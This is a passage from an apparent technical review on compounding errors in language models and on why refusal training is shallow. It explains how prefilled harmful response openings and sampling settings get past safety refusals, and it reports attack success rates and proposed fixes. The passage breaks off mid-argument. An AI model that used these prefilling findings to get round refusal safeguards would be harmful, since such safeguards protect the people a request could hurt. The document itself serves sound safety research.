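The theorem assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, which fits language poorly because people don't always continue a sentence in the same way. For experts who vary their actions, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and when each step is scored separately, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². Querying the expert can't remove this quadratic growth in general, but the growth becomes linear if no single action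 changes the expected outcome much. If the whole response gets one score, the bound still doesn't depend on length.

Querying an expert can also help in other ways. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can query the expert may ignore the first action and learn the correction, while one that has only demonstrations must learn the first action.

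Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show that the comparison also depends on how we measure the expert's work. The theorems above measure it in whole runs, so labeling a run of 100 steps counts the same as labeling a run of 10. Li and Zhang count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger asks for one label per round, in a state picked at random from the learner's latest run. Its guarantee is better than cloning's as long as a label given on request takes much less than R/u times as much work as one in a recorded demonstration. With R = 100 and u = 1, R/u is 100, so the condition holds even if a requested label takes several times as much work. In simulations of four robots, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

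### When the model can't match the expert

If the policy class does not contain the expert, cloning can become sensitive to length again. This could happen when a small model learns from a larger one, as Meta's smaller Llama 2 models did. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's distance from the expert by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole responses, which is zero when the two are identical. Even with unlimited data, next-token training can pick a model whose distance is about T times that of the best model in the class.

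For example, suppose one available model copies the expert perfectly on 99.9 percent of requests but gets every token badly wrong on the rest, while another is slightly off at every token of every response. On each request it gets wrong, the first model has a large loss at all T positions. With long responses, these losses can outweigh the second model's small ones, so training selects the second model.

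If the best available distance is 0.001 and responses have 100 tokens, the trained model's distance could be around 0.1, ignoring constants. The possible loss on a quality score between 0 and 1 is the square root of the distance, which is about 3 percentage points at a distance of 0.001 and about 32 at 0.1.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this factor of T in general. The proof even covers some methods that train on the learner's own states. However, it uses a task in which the best model's distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᵀ, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in practice.

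The data contain enough information to avoid the problem. A method that compares the probabilities of whole responses can come within a constant factor of the best model, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can get close to this guarantee in general, even for a simplified kind of language model.

### What the bounds cover

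All of these theorems bound an average over runs that begin in the task's normal starting states. For a language model, such a state is a typical request and an empty response. The learner then chooses every action itself, so a state contributes to the average only as often as the learner reaches it. If a clone agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits, ε is 0 and J(π) equals J(π*), whatever the clone would do in other states. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a learner that someone else has placed in a state it would never have reached on its own.

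## Do errors compound in language models?

The theorems give an upper bound on how much a cloned learner's errors can grow, but the actual growth in a language model has to be measured by experiment. Researchers have disagreed about it since at least 2019.

### Teacher forcing as behavior cloning

If prefixes are states and tokens are actions, the next state is the current prefix with the chosen token added to the end. Arora and colleagues use this correspondence to show that teacher forcing and behavior cloning are equivalent. The log loss for behavior cloning is the sum of −log π(action | state) over the expert's demonstrations. Replacing states with prefixes and actions with tokens gives the teacher-forcing loss, so the two procedures train the same model.

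To count errors, Arora and colleagues needed a loss that is zero when a model copies the expert perfectly. Log loss doesn't meet this requirement: if writers follow some phrase with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, a model that has learned those probabilities exactly still has a log loss of 0.69 on either word. Arora and colleagues therefore subtract the expert's own log loss, which leaves the KL divergence of the model from the expert at each prefix. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the model's weights, so removing it doesn't affect training.

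If ε is the average divergence on the expert's prefixes, they put the total over T self-written tokens between Tε, where errors don't compound, and T²ε. Neither limit is guaranteed when the loss is a KL divergence. The derivation of T²ε assumes a loss of at most 1 per step, and a KL divergence can be larger. The total could also fall below Tε if the model does better on its own prefixes than on the expert's.

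*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) argues against calling teacher forcing biased. Summed over a whole text, the teacher-forcing loss measures, up to a constant, how far the model's own writing is from the training data. A model that matched the data perfectly would also write like the data when continuing its own prefixes. Exposure bias can therefore arise only because real models match the data imperfectly.

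### The dispute over earlier models

He et al. trained two models on Wikipedia articles and tested how well they continued different prefixes. Each prefix began with the first 20 tokens of a real article. The next 20 to 60 tokens came either from the same article or from the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. If exposure bias distorts text more and more, continuations of the model's own text should be worse than continuations of the real article, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

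The difference in quality between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own text was small, and it didn't grow as the preceding text got longer. Most automatic quality scores differed by less than 1 percent. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations an average of 3.74 after 20 tokens of real text and 3.72 after 20 tokens of the model's own. After 60 tokens, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted the preceding text differed by about 3 percent at every length.

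He and colleagues also compared single next-token predictions. They needed an expert whose exact probabilities they could read, so they trained a 4-layer model on text written by a 16-layer one. The small model's predictions were 1 to 3 percent further from the expert's on its own prefixes than on prefixes the expert wrote, again with no upward trend. ScratchGAN, which is trained without teacher forcing, mostly did better on its own prefixes.

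He and colleagues then damaged some prefixes on purpose. Shuffling the words of a prefix nearly doubled the small model's distance from the expert on the next token, but the damage faded as a model kept writing. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating. The model recovered the ability to write plausible Wikipedia prose. A shuffled prefix gives it no other direction to follow, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would abandon a coherent but wrong line of text.

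Arora and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it write until the text ended or reached 512 tokens. Their expert was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. The table shows how far the total exceeded Tε under six decoding methods, which are rules for picking each token.

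| Decoding method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search (tracks the five most probable continuations) | 69.7% |
| Greedy (always picks the most probable token) | 61.0% |
| Top-p sampling (leaves out the least probable 6 percent) | 48.7% |
| Plain sampling (follows the model's probabilities) | 39.4% |
| Top-k sampling (uses only the 100 most probable tokens) | 35.4% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 (evens out the probabilities) | 24.8% |

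The amounts are far smaller than in the theorem's worst case, although the growth is almost quadratic. With 512 tokens, the worst case, T²ε, is 512 times Tε. The largest total in the table is 1.7 times Tε.

Decoding accounts for much of the effect, since the weights and ε are the same in every row. Only plain sampling uses the probabilities the model learned. Greedy decoding and beam search turn the model into a different policy, which often gets stuck in loops. In one of the paper's examples, greedy GPT-2 writes that the blockade was broken on 23 December and then keeps repeating the sentence. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling, which avoids most such loops.

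They also studied shorter texts. If the excess under plain sampling rose linearly to 39 percent at 512 tokens, it would be about 5 percent over the first 60, which could be hard to see in scores for text quality.

The choice of expert matters too. The small model in He and colleagues' study had trained on text from the expert they compared it with. GPT-2 had not trained on text from Arora and colleagues' expert, so some of the growing divergence could come from GPT-2 drifting away from the style of Wikipedia without making more mistakes. Arora and colleagues' expert had also trained on human-written prefixes, so its predictions may be a poor standard for what should follow a page of repetition.

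Later researchers often avoid this mismatch by studying distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one that can also serve as the expert. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of Arora and colleagues' measure this way. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares the error a small model accumulates on reference prefixes with the error it accumulates on its own prefixes, and the gap grows with length. But these errors are running totals, so the gap would also grow if each token were a constant 2 percent worse on the model's own prefixes. This result alone therefore doesn't show that errors compound.

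Foster and colleagues tested their theory on strings of brackets. One small GPT-2-style model (the learner) learned from another (the expert) to close every open bracket in the right order, and it scored only if the whole string was valid. In their introduction, they describe performance as largely independent of length, with some qualifications. But in their detailed results, the gap between learner and expert grew with length when the number of demonstrations stayed the same. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex rule, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. This explanation fits their theorem, but the experiment can't show whether the gap grew because errors compounded or because the task became harder.

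### Failure on long tasks

Long responses can often contain errors even if the errors don't affect one another. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that a response of n tokens is entirely correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this formula holds only if errors are independent, which is doubtful for a model that bases each token on the ones before it.

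Even if the formula is right, models may still be able to complete long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, which rises to 693 steps at 99.9 percent.

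Whether errors compound depends on whether the error rate itself rises. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat a simple operation, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. If errors were independent, the share of perfect answers would fall exponentially as the tasks got longer. It fell faster than that on all 19 accuracy curves, staying high at first and then dropping sharply at lengths between 7 and 344.

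Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, though they leave the mechanism open. But one mistake is enough to make an answer count as wrong, so mistakes after the first can't lower the score for that problem. The first mistake must itself become more likely in longer problems, perhaps because the model finds it harder to keep its place. (Each prompt contained ten problems, so a mistake in one could still have affected the next.)

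### Mistakes in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models a dictionary in which each word stands for a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

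Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

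Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as Sinha and colleagues inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but inserted mistakes still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled self-conditioning.

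They suggest that this happens because a model predicts likely continuations, and another wrong answer is likely after a run of wrong answers. Under self-conditioning, the model fails by continuing a pattern in the prefix, whereas in the usual account of exposure bias it fails because the prefix is unfamiliar.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a test related to that of Sinha and colleagues. In this test, a wrong answer appears in the conversation as the user's suggestion or the model's earlier reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. In tests on smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14 percent. When the conversation contained a working program instead, the models tended to reuse its approach even though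 others would have worked. A tendency to continue what is already in the conversation can explain this reuse, but errors can't, because the program was correct.

Explicit reasoning removed the effect in Sinha and colleagues' task. Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. The reasoning of the Qwen3 models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have stayed accurate because they ignored the mistakes. Deleting old turns helped models that don't reason.

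A model can't ignore mistakes as easily when its task is to examine them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. Accuracy generally fell by 10 to 20 percent, and still fell substantially when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9 to 17.5 percent, but GPT-5's only from 88.8 to 88.1 percent. The drafts came from a few selected models, so this is evidence about faulty text in general more than about a model's own mistakes.

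### Separating the parts of a long task

A falling score on a long task doesn't show which part of the task is failing. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without explicit reasoning, with its own answers in the history. At each step, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to increase a counter by one, then either flag a duplicate if the code had appeared before or copy the code and add the numbers if it hadn't. Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs.

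The counter was right in all 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed at about 0.4 percent per step, although the data are also consistent with a twofold rise. Only the recognition of duplicates clearly got worse, with the rate of first errors rising from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

The details suggest that memory, rather than compounding, caused that rise. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often in the second half of a run than in the first. The additional errors came from missing repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which could appear only late in a run, and from flagging new codes as duplicates. The error rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that performance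 can decline with length even without mistakes in the history.

Serval also planted a mistake by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, so every later value was wrong even though the model added one correctly each time. The copying program in Kääriäinen's example behaves the same way, since a single error makes what follows wrong without making new errors more likely. When Serval stated the correct count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

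### Gradual accumulation and conditioning on the prefix

"Errors compound" can therefore mean two things. A model may gradually become more likely to go wrong as it writes, or it may condition on what it has already written, so that a change in the prefix changes what comes next. Serval's planted mistake had lasting effects even though the counter did not tend to fail more as length increased. Duplicate recognition got worse with length, apparently even without earlier mistakes.

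The cleanest evidence for conditioning comes from an experiment with no mistakes and very little text. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong set the first answer to yes or no and measured how the odds of a yes to the second question changed. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so the token caused the shift. The shift appeared in models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including three base models. Armstrong traced it to a single direction in each model's internal activations, and removing that direction left at most 17 percent of the effect.

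A language model can recover from a mistake in the text it is continuing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by inserting an error into reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after the error and having the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 27.8 percent of cases. The model corrected the error in 26.9 percent and reached the right answer without addressing it in the other 45.3 percent. These recoveries are a stronger form of self-recovery than a return to fluent prose, because the model had to reach a specific answer.

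The evidence that models condition on their prefixes is strong, because researchers changed the prefixes directly and saw the effect in many models. The size of the effect depends on the task and on whether the model reasons first. The evidence for gradual accumulation is mixed. Models fail disproportionately often on longer tasks, but limits on memory and attention may explain much of that, and in ordinary prose the measured excess ranged from almost nothing to 70 percent, far below T²ε. Accumulation also needs many tokens to have much effect, while a single token was enough in Armstrong's experiment.

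## Does compounding error explain refusals that stop at the first tokens?

Imitation-learning theory explains well why refusal training doesn't determine what a model does after a harmful start to its response, but it explains much less well why the model then complies. The growth of errors with length, which gives compounding error its name, seems to play only a small part.

### Refusal training as imitation

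In refusal training, the expert is the annotator who wrote the reference refusal. Annotators refuse from the first word, so the demonstrations contain only states that begin a refusal, such as an empty response, "I", and "I can't".

The supervised loss has a term for each prefix in the refusal data, but none for a prefix in which a harmful answer has begun. Suppose two models make identical predictions after every prefix in that data, but after a harmful start one would refuse and the other would comply. Their losses on the data are equal, so minimizing the loss can't favor either. Which one training produces depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalizes. Adding more refusals of the same kind doesn't add the missing terms, just as more laps of good driving didn't teach the program in the racing game how to get back from the edge.

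RLHF could teach the model to recover from a harmful opening, because it trains on responses the model writes itself. Qi and colleagues argue that it rarely does. Suppose the model opens harmfully in one of every ten responses to harmful requests. A batch of 10,000 responses then contains about 1,000 that could teach it to recover. But the model can also increase its reward by opening harmfully less often. Once the rate has dropped to one in 10,000, a batch of the same size contains, on average, only one useful response. As the model gets better at opening with a refusal, it has fewer chances to learn how to recover when it doesn't. Qi and colleagues note a connection to exploration in reinforcement learning, the requirement that a learner try enough different states, but they don't develop it formally.

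He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the link to imitation learning explicit in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, a study of how to remove a bad behavior once a model has acquired it. Citing both Qi and colleagues and the DAgger paper, they hypothesize that the removal will last longer if the model can recover from a wider range of partly misaligned states than it reaches in on-policy training. DAgger collects the states that the current learner reaches. They therefore also start the learner from prefixes that the misbehaving model wrote, because the improved model would seldom write them.

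### Slips the model makes on its own

Qi and colleagues' experiment with sampling settings suggests that a model's own errors can also lead to harmful answers. The experiment produced harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9 percent of the HEx-PHI requests. If harmful starts came only from attackers, "compounding error" would be an odd name for the problem, since the model would have made no initial error.

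The 54.9 percent figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 49 answers was harmful. The experiment sampled one answer per request at each of 20 temperatures, 20 values of top-p and 9 values of top-k, and counted only the most harmful one. It also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

The chance that any single answer is harmful could be far lower. If it were the same for every answer, and the answers were independent, we could find it by solving:

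1 − (1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.549

The solution is p ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percent. Some requests and settings are riskier than others, so the true average could be higher or lower. But a model that slips less than 2 percent of the time could produce the reported result, and Qi and colleagues measured about that rate for single answers at their usual settings (between 0 and 1.5 percent, depending on the experiment).

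The result also doesn't show where the slip happens. Qi and colleagues attribute it to missed refusal openings, and the rate fell to 11.3 percent after they trained the model on recovery examples. But half of the safety examples in that training were ordinary refusals with no harmful start, so the training may have made slips rarer as well as taught the model to recover from them.

### States that someone else imposes

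A prefilled start differs from a slip because the model didn't generate it. The theorems bound an average over the states that a policy visits, and a rare state hardly affects that average. If a prefix makes up one millionth of the training distribution and the model gets it wrong every time, it adds only 0.000001 to ε. A thousand such prefixes would add 0.001.

If a prefix has a share d of the distribution, the error rate on it can't exceed ε/d. With ε = 0.001 and d = 0.000001, this limit is 1,000, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 percent on that prefix, ε would have to be at most one in ten million.

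DAgger's guarantee has the same limitation, although it uses the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues require recoverability only in states that the learner reaches with positive probability. Nearly every prefix technically qualifies, because language models give almost every token some probability. But a prefix that appears once in a million responses still has almost no weight in the guarantee, even though an attacker can supply it every time.

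Prefilling tests one assumption in the derivation of T²ε, that every action after a first mistake is also wrong. The prefilled text is the mistake, and the rest of the response shows what the model does after it. But prefilling can't show whether total error grows with the square of the response's length, because a judge scores each response only once and the attacker decides when the mistake happens.

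The effect of longer harmful starts also looks more like a single switch from refusing to complying than a gradual accumulation of error. The attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat jumps to 42 percent when the response starts with five harmful tokens, then levels off at about 57 percent with longer starts. If each additional harmful token made the next one more likely, the rate should keep climbing.

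Newer models can fail even more abruptly. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a start of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent in several aligned models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. These rates come from searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so a response without one isn't necessarily harmful. They are also weak evidence on whether errors accumulate, because a model that has almost stopped refusing after 25 tokens can't get much worse. Llama-2-7B-Chat's plateau is better evidence because its failure rate could still have risen.

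### A model with two branches

A small model makes the difference between slipping and recovering easier to see. Suppose a response to a harmful request is always on one of two branches, refusal or harm. At the first token, the model slips onto the harmful branch with probability s. At each later token, it returns to refusal with probability r, and once it has returned it stays there. The probability that it is still on the harmful branch after n more tokens is:

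s(1 − r)ⁿ

With s = 0.01 and r = 0, the model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time. If someone supplies a harmful start, s becomes 1 and the rate rises to 100 percent. With r = 0.05, the probability that a harmful start continues for 50 tokens is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, so the two rates fall to about 0.08 percent and 8 percent.

| Slip probability s | Recovery probability r | Still harmful after 50 tokens, no start supplied | Still harmful after 50 tokens, harmful start supplied |
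|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08% | 7.7% |
| 0.13 | 0.05 | 1% | 7.7% |

Training that lowers s but leaves r unchanged produces the second row. Harmful answers become a hundred times rarer in ordinary use, but the model remains exactly as vulnerable to prefilling. The models in the first and last rows have the same rate of harmful answers without a harmful start, but when given a harmful start, the first is 13 times as likely as the last to stay on the harmful branch.

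Because r is constant, the model also predicts that a response that has been harmful for 40 tokens is as likely to recover at the next token as one that has been harmful for five. Llama-2-7B-Chat comes fairly close to this. Its ASR rises by about 15 percentage points between 5 and 40 tokens, with nearly all of the rise before the 20th, which suggests that recovery becomes somewhat less likely early on and then stops changing. If harmful tokens do have a cumulative effect, it appears in this rise, which is small compared with the jump of about 42 points over the first five tokens.

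The calculation can overstate safety when recovery is slow, because it counts a response that returns to refusal after 50 tokens as safe even if the response has already included something dangerous. For a request that a single sentence could answer, r has to be high enough to return the response to refusal within a few tokens. The model also assumes that a refusal never turns into a harmful answer later.

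### The Markov-chain analysis

The two-branch model is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A full language model is also a Markov chain if the state is everything in its context window, though the number of states is astronomical. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence to ask how deep in a response a model should be able to refuse. They call the position of the refusal the safety depth.

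Their analysis represents fine-tuning as a series of changes to a table of transition probabilities. Q₀ is the table before training. B is a table of adjustments, with positive entries for staying in a refusal and negative entries for leaving it. Each training step adds a smaller dose of B than the last, so after T steps the table is:

Q_T = Q₀ + α(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ)B

Here α sets the size of the adjustments, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they shrink. Kao and colleagues' main theorem says that the probability of leaving a refusal falls to δ or less if α is large enough and:

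T > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1

For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this takes 65 steps. Their worked example has one refusal state and one other state:

| Transition | Before training | After 65 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to refusal | 70% | About 100% |
| Refusal to other | 30% | About 0% |
| Other to refusal | 20% | 20% |
| Other to other | 80% | 80% |

(The formula overshoots here, giving values of about 1.5 and −0.5 for the refusal state. Kao and colleagues replace negative entries with zero and rescale each row so that it adds up to 1.)

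The last two rows don't change, because the example's adjustments for the other state are all zero. Training makes the chain better at staying in a refusal but no better at returning to one. A chain that starts outside refusal still returns quickly, since its r is 0.2 and the chance that it hasn't returned after 50 steps is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. But r was already 0.2 before training. If we set r to 0, every condition of the theorem still holds, and a chain that starts outside refusal never returns. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery from a prefilled start.

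Two of its assumptions are also hard to defend for language models. Fine-tuning changes weights that every state shares, so it can't adjust one row of the table and leave the others alone. Kao and colleagues also treat refusal as absorbing, meaning a response that has begun to refuse never turns harmful. But Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a long refusal can redirect it, so the assumption fails at least when someone other than the model writes the passage.

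Kao and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on 100 harmful instructions. Their method rotates the order of phrases in the training examples so that the refusal appears in different positions. On HEx-PHI, the average safety score of Google's Gemma 2B was 0.35 before this training, 0.42 after training on refusals that come first, 0.46 with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples and 0.61 with rotation. The scores came from a judge model with only about a billion parameters. *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, reports that rotation improved scores on six models. This is evidence that the position of refusals in the training data matters, but it is a weak test of the theorem because Kao and colleagues don't estimate Q₀ or B for any of the language models.

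They also argue that combining several models by majority vote can make up for shallow refusals in each. If the combined answer may be harmful at most 10 percent of the time, their bound allows each of five models to fail about 2 percent of the time, or each of 25 models about 29 percent. This assumes that the models fail independently. An attacker who gives them all the same harmful start removes that independence, and if their refusals are all shallow, a majority may well comply.

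Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, objects that this analysis describes the structure of a shallowly aligned model at inference time but doesn't explain why training produces one. Young looks for the explanation in the training gradients.

### Why the model falls back on compliance

Experiments can test the missing-coverage argument. If it is right, adding harmful starts to the training data should help, most of all on starts similar to those in the data. Correcting a model on its own outputs should help little with prefilled starts that the model almost never writes itself.

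Compounding error doesn't predict that a model will comply after a harmful start. The two models with equal losses could just as well be one that refuses after such a start and one that writes nonsense. Compounding error also doesn't predict how shallow a particular model's refusals will be. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the same refusal data left Llama3.1-8B much better protected against a harmful start than Gemma2-2B, so the difference must come from something other than what the data covered, such as the weights the models started with.

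The default probably comes from the base model. Deep in a harmful answer, aligned models predict the next token much as their base models do, and base models mostly comply. In this respect, a harmful start differs from the edge of the racetrack, where the driving program steered poorly because it had no useful experience there. A language model has read many explanations and sets of instructions in pretraining and has learned to continue them competently, so the state is missing only from its refusal training.

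Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to predict a response's continuation more confidently the longer the response has followed one course. They measured this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high. Their formal definition requires this probability to approach 1, which the measurements don't show. But even 0.5 is a high probability for one exact token in ordinary prose. Much of the rest probably goes to other ways of continuing the same answer, which leaves little for a refusal.

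Training for helpfulness may strengthen the tendency. Qi and colleagues observe that instruction training makes Llama-2-7B-Chat very confident in stock phrases of agreement when it answers normal requests. The model is therefore used to agreeing first and then giving the user what they asked for. A harmful start may put the model in a state that resembles thousands of its helpful demonstrations and none of its refusals. If so, the model is generalizing from the helpful demonstrations in its training data when it should be generalizing from the refusals.

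Zhang and colleagues' results count against another possible explanation, that the model can't detect that the answer it is continuing is harmful. They took harmful and harmless conversations, cut into the answers every 25 tokens, and inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A linear classifier that read the model's activations at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers let the model write from the inserted tokens, it often refused. For Claude Sonnet 4, this restored the refusal rate to over 95 percent even after 500 harmful tokens.

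Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harm throughout its answer but that this knowledge stays inaccessible during ordinary generation. However, the classifier did worse on the answer's last ordinary token than on the inserted tokens, so the inserted tokens may prompt the model to assess the text rather than reveal an assessment it had already made. Inserting them also opens a new turn with an empty prefix, which is where refusal training taught the model to refuse.

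The model has the information it needs to refuse in the middle of an answer, and it uses the same weights there as at the beginning. Imitation-learning theory doesn't explain why training that changed the first tokens so much had so little effect on the later ones.

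## Why would training change mostly the first tokens?

A language model uses the same weights at every position, so training that makes it refuse at the first token could also make it refuse in the middle of a harmful answer. Suppose a base model starts a refusal with probability 0.3 at the first token of a response and 0.001 at each token of a harmful answer, and training raises the first probability to 0.98. That is an increase of about 4.7 in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the same increase applied at every token, the chance of breaking off a harmful answer would rise from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent per token, and the model would nearly always stop within 50 tokens.

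Models with shallow refusals don't behave like this, and researchers have looked for the reason in the training gradients. Lyu and colleagues argue that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so it has little left to learn from the later tokens. Young argues that later tokens receive little or no training signal because they rarely change whether a response is harmful. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the signal weakens as the response goes on.

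### Refusals that the base model can already finish

Qi and colleagues found that a base model usually continues a refusal if someone supplies the opening. Lyu and colleagues build on this by assuming a strict form of autoregressive consistency, the tendency described earlier. For every response y in the training data and every ε above 0, there must be a position t_c after which the base model, P₀, is nearly certain of each next token:

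P₀(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

Any finite response meets this definition if t_c is its last position. The assumption therefore has consequences only if the model becomes nearly certain within a few tokens.

The proof uses the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Let A be the table of how fast each probability changes with each logit (the softmax Jacobian), and let ‖A‖² be the sum of its squared entries. If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, then:

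‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

A near-certain prediction is therefore hard to change. Lowering a token's logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.5 to 0.27, but a probability of 0.9999 only to 0.9997.

The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If C is an upper limit on how fast the logits change with the weights, each late token adds at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning. In DPO, a similar limit holds for the late tokens of both the preferred refusal and the rejected harmful answer.

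The main theorem extends this from one training step to many. Each step can make the model slightly less certain about late tokens, and the proof adds up these drops in certainty. If the steps are small enough, the model's predictions after t_c stay within a chosen distance of the base model's throughout training. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the opening tokens.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measured probabilities at later positions, around 0.5, support only a weaker version of this assumption. With ε = 0.5, the limit on each late token's contribution is 2C. But no token can contribute more than about 1.4C at any probability, so this limit adds no constraint.

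In supervised fine-tuning, each token in the training response pushes its own logit up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push for a token with a probability of 0.5 is half as strong as for one with a probability of 0. A typical refusal has many more late tokens than early ones.

The conclusion could still hold for refusals, because pulls from different examples can cancel. Suppose the base model gives "with" a probability of 0.5 after "I can't help". Each refusal that continues with "with" pulls that word's logit up with a strength of 0.5, and each refusal that uses another word pulls it down equally hard. If annotators write "with" half the time, the average pull is zero. The pulls cancel as long as the base model predicts each wording about as often as annotators use it, even if it is uncertain how a particular refusal continues. Lyu and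 colleagues don't make this argument, and it would fail if a company's refusals had an unusual style.

The limit on step size is also a problem. With ε = 0.01 and late predictions allowed to move by up to 0.1, the first token's probabilities can move by at most about 0.16 if its logits are no more sensitive to the weights than later ones. That is far too little to raise the chance of refusing from 30 percent to 98 percent. The theorem can describe successful refusal training only if the opening is much more sensitive to the weights than the rest of the response.

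The pull of 1 − p suggests a simpler reason why DPO changes the first tokens most. DPO also pushes down each token of the harmful answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A harmful opening with a probability of 0.7 starts with a push of 0.3, which grows to 0.9 as its probability falls to 0.1. A later harmful token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. The loss flattens once the refusal is far enough ahead of the harmful answer, so training can end before the later tokens have changed much.

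### Tokens that decide whether a response is harmful

Young's argument is purely mathematical and fits RLHF best, because it assumes that the model trains on responses it samples itself. Every complete response y gets a harm score from 0 to 1, and training minimizes:

λ × E[Harm(y)] + KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the model in training, E means the average over its responses, and λ sets how much harm counts compared with moving away from the base model. Three definitions then measure how much each token matters:

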